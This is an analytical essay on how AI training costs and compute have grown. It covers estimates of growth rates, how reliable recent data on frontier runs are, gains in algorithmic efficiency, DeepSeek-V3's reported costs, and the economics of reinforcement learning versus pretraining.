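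Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At their growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, cost about $500 million, so spending was ahead of the projection.

### Why the published growth rates disagree

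Published estimates of how fast training cost grows range from 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Because growth compounds, a run becomes 80 times as expensive over five years at 2.4-fold annual growth and 525 times as expensive at 3.5-fold.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable systems (Epoch AI, 2023) | 2009–2022 | 3.1-fold |
| Large-scale systems only (Epoch AI, 2023) | 2015–2022 | 1.6-fold |
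| Top ten by compute, amortised cost (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2023 | 2.4-fold |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2023 | 3.0-fold |
| The same, at rental prices (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2023 | 2.5-fold |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI, 2026) | Recent years | 3.5-fold |

The choice of models makes the largest difference. The first two rows come from the same 2023 report. Its large-scale group included the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which made later growth look slow. The report noted that this difference in growth rates could not last, since ordinary systems would soon overtake the large ones. Extending the slow trend gave a cost of about $80 million for a large-scale model at the start of 2030. GPT-4 reached half that within weeks of the report's publication, and Grok 4 passed it in 2025.

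The 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold rates also cover different models. For the 2.4-fold rate, Cottier and colleagues included every kind of system from 2016 onwards, and some early game-playing systems were expensive for their time. The 3.5-fold rate describes a trend in language models alone that began in 2020.

The eight-month doubling time in the title of Epoch AI's page on training costs amounts to 2.8-fold growth a year, but the text below it gives 2.4-fold growth, a doubling every nine and a half months. Cottier and colleagues found a doubling time of about eight months when they excluded Google's chips (TPUs), so the treatment of those chips could account for a difference of this size.

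Comparing two record-setting models gives a growth rate between the extremes. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, took 24 times as much compute to train and cost about 12 times as much. That is about fourfold growth a year in compute and threefold in cost. Threefold a year is a reasonable single figure for planning.

These smooth rates don't show when the growth happened. In the same Epoch AI table, OpenAI Five, the Dota program, cost about $4 million to train in 2019. No model clearly exceeded that until GPT-3.5, at $5 million, in November 2022. GPT-4 then cost $40 million less than four months later. By these figures, the cost of the most expensive run barely rose for three years after OpenAI won at Dota, as we would expect if the prestige argument were right.

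But the flat stretch depends on how TPUs are priced. The table lists Google's PaLM language model at $3 million in April 2022. Valuing its chips like comparable Nvidia ones would more than double that figure and make it a new record. Training compute also kept rising, with PaLM using 37 times the compute reported for OpenAI Five. At most, the period shows that sponsors held the cost of a single run steady for a while as computation got cheaper.

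### How good the recent data are

In September 2026, the largest training run that outsiders had enough information to estimate was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It based this on xAI's statements about its previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training, and it warned that xAI's statements were often vague.

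Epoch AI calculated that cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity, and both methods gave $490 million. Both start from the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement isn't evidence that the number is right. The estimates of hours and operations are also somewhat hard to reconcile. The chips would have had to run at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the usual 30–50%, to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or perhaps one of the estimates is inaccurate.

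Estimates for OpenAI's models are no more certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million to $790 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Sometimes developers disclose so little that Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates can help regulators find models that may exceed a legal threshold, but they can't be used to test whether compute is still growing. A better training method raises a model's scores, so the estimate goes up even if the developer used no more compute.

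The data on models is incomplete even for years with better disclosure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a compute estimate. It also warns that models enter the data some time after training, and that models that developers never announce don't enter at all. The gap in cost data has since widened. At the beginning of December 2026, Epoch AI's cost table had only one model released after August 2024, Grok 4.

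The same table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of the earlier estimate, and its cost at $600,000. The lower compute figure roughly covers updating the network, but not playing the millions of practice games. OpenAI counted Dota the same way. By this count, Google's translation system had already used ten times as much compute in 2016, so there was no long wait for a new record after AlphaGo Zero. But the practice games also ran on chips that somebody had to pay for, so the larger compute figure is the better guide to what DeepMind was willing to spend.

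Epoch AI's cost table has no entry for any model released in 2026, including GPT-6, which Epoch AI had expected to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, still treated a publicly announced training run above 10^27 FLOP as a future milestone that November.

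Developers have enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, or nearly one on the scale of Grok 4. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in under four months. It is unknown whether any developer has used a whole site for one run, and this can't be worked out from total spending because a company's compute bill also covers experiments and inference.

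One outside group, the independent evaluator METR, has seen internal figures. It studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Compute could still have grown at its old rate or more slowly, so the finding doesn't show whether Anthropic has passed Grok 4's training compute. Few developers still publish their training details, so a new record could easily have gone unnoticed. The seventeen months without a larger known run are therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

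## Whether cheaper methods reduce spending

According to the second half of the prestige argument, cheaper methods replace a giant run once researchers know its result is possible. Go fits this well, since one programmer cut the cost of a superhuman program to about $30,000. But cheaper methods affect the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance differently from the cost of building the best model of the day. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level has been falling about 13-fold a year, while the cost of training a frontier language model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

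### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

The 13-fold estimate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each date since 2023, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score. The cost depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens the model uses, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. On average, the cost fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year.

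In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for four hundredths of a cent. (The scale starts at the score a guesser would get, so 75% means 81.25% correct answers.)

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, dropping 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they have not tested this explanation.

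The 13-fold figure describes the price of running models, so it reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms. One reader objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall. Another pointed out that real work also involves retries and human checking, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests. Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

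Falling prices put pressure on a developer that stops improving its models. If the price of a new capability falls 66% each quarter for a year and sales volume stays the same, the first quarter brings in two-thirds of the year's revenue. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes a similar point about open models, which anyone can download. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so companies must keep building better models or compete on other services.

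### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, with hardware held fixed. The simplest way to measure it is to pick a level and compare how much compute successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold since AlexNet, halving every 16 months.

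The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level chosen. Older methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so newer ones don't look much better. Erdil finds in *Algorithmic progress* that the estimate can differ about tenfold between an easy level and a hard one. Hernandez and Brown also warned that their method misses much of the progress that makes a result possible for the first time. An older method might have needed so much compute to reach that result that nobody ever ran it.

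Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or an older collection of text. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and replaced the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow as methods improve:

effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

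effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so better methods make effective compute grow at a continuous annual rate of a + b. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which means effective compute grew about 2.8-fold a year from better methods alone. Growth in actual compute still contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

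### Savings that need large runs

By this estimate, language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to get the same result. Ho and colleagues had in effect assumed that this gain was the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the amount of compute.

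Removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time showed that most gave less than a twofold gain. Another experiment compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loss that was easy to reach and 29 at a harder one. Extending the resulting curves to about 10^22 FLOP of training compute, typical of a notable 2023 model, gives the following gains.

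| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

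These are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. They depend heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, and few researchers have tuned large LSTMs carefully. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Nanochat, a small modern model, gives a rough check on the 2.8-fold estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post sceptical of claims that efficiency improves exponentially, notes that nanochat matches GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost. The two models are roughly seven years apart, so the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year, everything else improved about 1.8-fold a year, well below the estimate.

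If the largest savings appear only in large runs, a sponsor who gives up large runs also gives up some of the savings. It may also be harder to discover new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test the biggest advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula:

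capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

With algorithm quality and compute both at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling algorithm quality alone changes nothing, doubling compute alone gives 20,000, and doubling both gives 40,000. But the paper also suggests that causation may run the other way, and that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected larger runs. In that case, they might find more methods that suit small runs if compute stopped growing.

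### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the most famous case of cheap training. Its reported training cost of $5.576 million consisted of $5.328 million for pretraining, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and $10,000 for post-training. Pretraining took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. If each chip cost $30,000, including its share of servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the reported training cost.

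Besides the earlier research, the reported cost leaves out staff and the training of a separate reasoning model, from DeepSeek's R1 series, that was used to help train V3. Leaving out that model's training is one reason the reported post-training cost was so small.

Still, DeepSeek's final training run was cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the run's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. DeepSeek used several methods to save compute and time.

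The mixture of experts reduced the number of operations. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 contains many small networks, called experts, and sends a token to only eight of them, plus any that process every token. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that helps decide which tokens it receives. The training program lowers the score when the expert gets too many tokens and raises it when the expert gets too few.

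DeepSeek made each operation faster by using 8-bit arithmetic, which can represent far fewer distinct values than 16-bit arithmetic. As a result, one extreme value can make all the numbers that share its scale less accurate. To limit this, DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

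The experts sit on different machines, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek reduced waiting by scheduling the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving, and by sending each token to at most four machines.

V3 still follows the usual scaling formulas. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses them to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

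Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that V3's efficiency was not very unusual, because the compute needed for a given performance already falls about threefold a year. But at that rate a tenfold saving takes about two years, and V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1. Much of the difference is probably because Meta chose a dense model when it could have used a mixture of experts, which already existed.

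Demand for computing power kept growing after V3 and its successor R1 became famous in early 2025, although many commentators predicted at the time that developers would need fewer chips. That July, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about 150 times V3's compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts recent growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

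These figures contradict the prediction that demand for compute would fall, but they include inference and experiments, so they don't show whether the largest training runs kept growing.

DeepSeek was not trying to save money. Its chief executive said the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that "money has never been the problem for us." Such a company would probably use more chips if it could get them.

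### Why followers can train cheaply

DeepSeek used its reasoning model to teach V3 by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher solves problems step by step and checks its work, and the student learns to imitate these solutions. Distillation costs less than reinforcement learning because the student starts with worked solutions, while a model learning the same skill by reinforcement learning has to produce many attempts, most of which fail on hard problems.

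But someone has to pay to train the model that others copy. Suppose a leader spends $500 million on a model and a follower spends $5 million to come close to it. If the leader then stops training better models, followers may cut the cost of matching that model to $1 million, but they will have no better model to copy. A follower that wants to go further has to discover new skills itself and pay for the failed attempts.

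Epoch AI's post on the DeepSeek debate distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers match a level of capability that others have already reached. The performance effect makes the largest training runs more productive. Distillation mostly has the access effect. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to the network to have both effects, because they should also work at larger scales.

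A small company could use a new method to take the lead cheaply, without copying anyone. So far, followers have mostly stayed slightly behind the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had the cybersecurity skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. A lag that short gives the leader little time to earn back its costs, so cheap copying could eventually discourage anyone from leading.

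### Halve the budget or train a better model

If a new method doubles efficiency, a developer that spent $100 million on a model could train the same model for $50 million. It could also keep spending $100 million and get twice the effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by efficiency. Or it could spend more, because each improvement now costs half as much.

The best choice depends on the value of extra capability. If V(E) is the value in dollars of a model with effective compute E, and one dollar buys e units of effective compute, then

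profit = V(E) − E ÷ e

The budget is E ÷ e. If returns diminish, profit is highest where the last unit of effective compute is worth exactly what it costs, so V′(E) = 1 ÷ e. Multiplying both sides by E gives

best budget = E × V′(E)

The right-hand side is 100 times the value of the last 1% of effective compute. When efficiency improves, the developer moves to a higher E, and its budget rises only if 1% more effective compute is worth more dollars at that level than at the old one. So **spending rises if each doubling of effective compute is worth more than the one before**.

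The table shows three invented markets after the new method arrives. Before it arrived, the best budget in each was $100 million. The first row gives the cost of each further doubling, and the other rows give the value of that doubling.

| $ millions | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Best budget now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50 | 100 | 200 | |
| Value in a growing market | 80 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
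| Value in a steady market | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Value in a satisfied market | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

In the growing market, the developer buys two doublings and its budget rises to $200 million. In the steady market, it buys one and spends the same as before. In the satisfied market, the first doubling costs more than it is worth, so the developer trains the old model again and saves $50 million. A sponsor that only wants to win a benchmark it can already win is in the satisfied market.

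Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about two-thirds as much as the previous one. For spending to rise, the later increase must be worth more than the earlier one, so each unit of loss it removes must be worth over 1.5 times as much.

Computers have met this condition at some times and not at others. Epoch AI's post cites an estimate that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold from 1945 to 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but its share fell after the dot-com crash. The post suggests that consumers may have had all the computing they wanted, since a second phone adds little to the first. Outside computing, more efficient cars tend to reduce spending on fuel, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

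According to the post, AI should stay in the growing market because it could replace human labour. Wages and benefits make up about 60% of the US economy, compared with 0.6% for all computing hardware when the post appeared. The post also cites a more than thousandfold rise in spending on AI compute while algorithms improved. Spending can therefore grow while efficiency improves, but it might have grown for other reasons, or grown even faster without the savings.

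### Whether large budgets keep their advantage

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the 2025 paper that compares a fixed $1,000 budget with a growing one, gives a reason to expect the satisfied market. Its scaling law is

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × (effective compute)^−0.155

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with a frontier developer whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year. Both start when $1,000 is a frontier budget. The paper dates this to 2017 and assumes that $1,000 then bought 10^20 FLOP. For both developers, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

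| Years since the start | Frontier budget | Frontier model's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The paper also tests what happens if investment grows more slowly or stops growing after five years, and finds that the advantage hardly changes. If that is right, developers would lose little by levelling off their spending.

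The evidence for convergence is mixed. In the paper's comparison of commercial models, the best ones at a fixed low price have been catching up with the best at any price, but price here means the cost of running a model. In its comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seems to be constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two additional authors, proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with a maximum, such as an exam score, but can last or keep growing on a measure without one. In chess, for example, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute no longer helps against humans, but it can still help one chess program beat another.

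The same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and the model must get them all right. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

0.69 ÷ error rate per step

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without an error, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance on a 138-step task. The models differ by only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but the better one can do tasks twice as long. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so the improvement is worth the cost only if customers value longer tasks highly. Even a tiny lead can be valuable if a contract goes only to the best model.

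Another weakness is the assumption that small and large developers benefit equally from new algorithms. The work on LSTMs and transformers suggests that small developers benefit less. Frontier companies can also keep some methods secret. If algorithms improved twofold a year for the small developer and 2.8-fold for the large one, the gap after ten years would be 0.16 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues reply that, on a measure with a maximum, such differences delay convergence but do not prevent it, as long as some progress reaches everyone.

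The 2025 paper explains convergence by saying that all models are approaching the same target, the distribution of human text. But reinforcement learning and model-generated data can teach skills that people never wrote down, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds for models trained this way.

Recent rankings do not show whether cheaper methods reduce spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the top four companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. But all four have enormous budgets, so their closeness doesn't show that a small budget is enough. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. Open models briefly caught up with closed ones in 2024 but fell behind again in 2025.

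Fogelson and colleagues expect both outcomes, in different markets. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours will eventually find a cheap model good enough, while one who wants to give AI longer and longer projects will keep benefiting from a more expensive model.

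## How compute moved from one large run to many other uses

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 looked more like a plateau in training compute than anything since the years after AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI had trained each full generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that pace, GPT-5 would have taken around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and took an estimated 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

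Other developers were also getting better results without much larger runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 56-fold over that period. A few companies trained much larger models, so the record for training compute kept rising, but those models were not always the best.

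### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained this way could match one with about ten times as much pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same performance. The factor of ten is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

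OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or increased post-training until GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Larger-scale post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and good practice tasks, which take time to design. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI risked losing revenue. Epoch AI inferred these motives from outside the company. If it is right, OpenAI was partly trying to keep customers, a motive the prestige argument leaves out.

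OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Using that many for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", Josh You said, because OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and customers. Probably only xAI's Colossus site in Memphis was large enough for such a run. Other developers would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient.

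Probably no one could have kept up OpenAI's old pace. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year, and even a hundredfold increase every three years requires nearly five times as much.

The savings from post-training could not last long either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

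### Whether growth resumed with GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), described Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far and reported that OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on that many GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

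Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training lasted 90 to 120 days and puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. The chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual utilisation, that gives a rough estimate of Astra's training compute:

100,000 chips × 90 to 120 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30% to 50% ≈ 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

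The duration is the weakest number here because Infobae gives no source for it, but it is at least plausible. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in March 2026 that the company was using the Texas site to train what he thought would be the world's best model. The page's guess is that he meant GPT-6, which came out nearly six months later.

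If these figures are about right, Epoch AI's forecast was correct. Even 90 days at 15% utilisation would come to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Astra probably also used more compute than Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Growth did not return to its old rate, though. Astra came out 18 months after GPT-4.5 and used perhaps two to five times as much compute, which implies growth of 1.8 to 3 times a year. If the record had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release.

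The next run may be much larger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI to use 400,000 GPUs for it, according to Infobae, which gives no starting date. That many of the same chips running for the same time would perform roughly 2 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Much less is public about other developers' models. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with one, Grok 3, in February 2025. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to check that forecast properly.

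### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Software compares each answer with a known one or runs tests on the code, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In common versions, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so developers need harder problems as the model improves.

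Each token in an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to write and another 6 to learn from. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The model writes 160 billion tokens, and writing and learning from them takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

Pretraining takes three-quarters as much compute as reinforcement learning on the same number of tokens, and it teaches the model far more. Pretraining compares every prediction with the actual next token, while reinforcement learning may provide only one result, right or wrong, for a whole attempt. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from pretraining.

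Reinforcement learning also uses chips less fully than pretraining does. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

At 25% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, each operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.5 times as much. A developer would therefore spend equally on the two stages when reinforcement learning used 40% as many FLOP as pretraining. This means a chart of training compute can understate a rise in spending.

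### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate the returns to more compute. The charts show o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Letting the model think for 100 times as many tokens raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.

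Both lines are roughly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb,

increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in thinking tokens)^2

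Ten times as much reinforcement learning thus gives about the same benefit as three times as many tokens. At first, this took little extra compute because reinforcement learning made up so little of the total. The table sets pretraining compute to 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes total training compute.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
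|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

Each row brings roughly the same improvement, but the last step costs far more than the first. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggests the company had already reached the third row in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

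Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match a full GPT generation, which meant about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He takes this to be worth 1,000 times as much thinking, and squares that to get a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The figure of 1,000 looks too high for one of his two sources. Jones found in the board game Hex that ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search, so 100 times as much would replace about 225 times as much. Squaring 225 gives an increase of about 50,000 times. Nobody could afford even that increase once reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining.

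Ord's rule comes mainly from a few charts that one company published without the absolute amounts of compute. It also describes existing methods, and better ones could change the slope. Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. But Astra also had more pretraining, so the faster rise does not show that reinforcement learning became more productive.

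Khatri and colleagues tested how predictable these returns are in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They varied the details of the training method and measured the share of held-out problems that the model solved. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

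C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain, and using 100 times C_mid brings 99%. Near the middle of the curve, the score rises almost in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as in the charts that Ord used.

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling on performance, while others mainly reduced the compute needed to approach it. With a stable method, Khatri and colleagues could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part, which makes large reinforcement learning runs easier to plan. The findings also support Epoch AI's view that OpenAI needed experiments before it could scale up, since a developer that commits to a poor method may reach a low ceiling however much it spends.

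### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have it generate more tokens before answering. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 14 times as many tokens to reach 70% on a science test as models trained with about 10^25 FLOP. This is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex.

Which option is cheaper depends on how many questions people ask:

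break-even number of questions = extra training cost ÷ saving per question

Suppose a small model costs $10 million to train and a large one $100 million. By the Chinchilla rule, the large model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token costs 3.2 times as much. But it needs only a fourteenth as many tokens per answer, so each answer is about 4.4 times cheaper. If an answer costs 1 cent from the large model and 4.4 cents from the small one, the large model recovers its extra $90 million in training costs after about 2.6 billion questions. OpenAI has around a billion users, so three questions from each would be enough. For a few very hard problems, paying for longer thinking is cheaper than training a larger model.

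Developers now sell this choice to customers. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 with a "max" setting that gives the model more time to reason, and an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. On three benchmarks, adding agents produced better results in less time but used more tokens.

Ord notes that for some models and benchmarks, longer thinking stops raising scores before they reach 80%. The cost of longer thinking also recurs with every use. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Ord attributes most of the gain from reasoning training to the model's ability to use about 30 times as many tokens. That training may have added only 1% to the training bill, but each answer at the higher level of performance costs 30 times as much.

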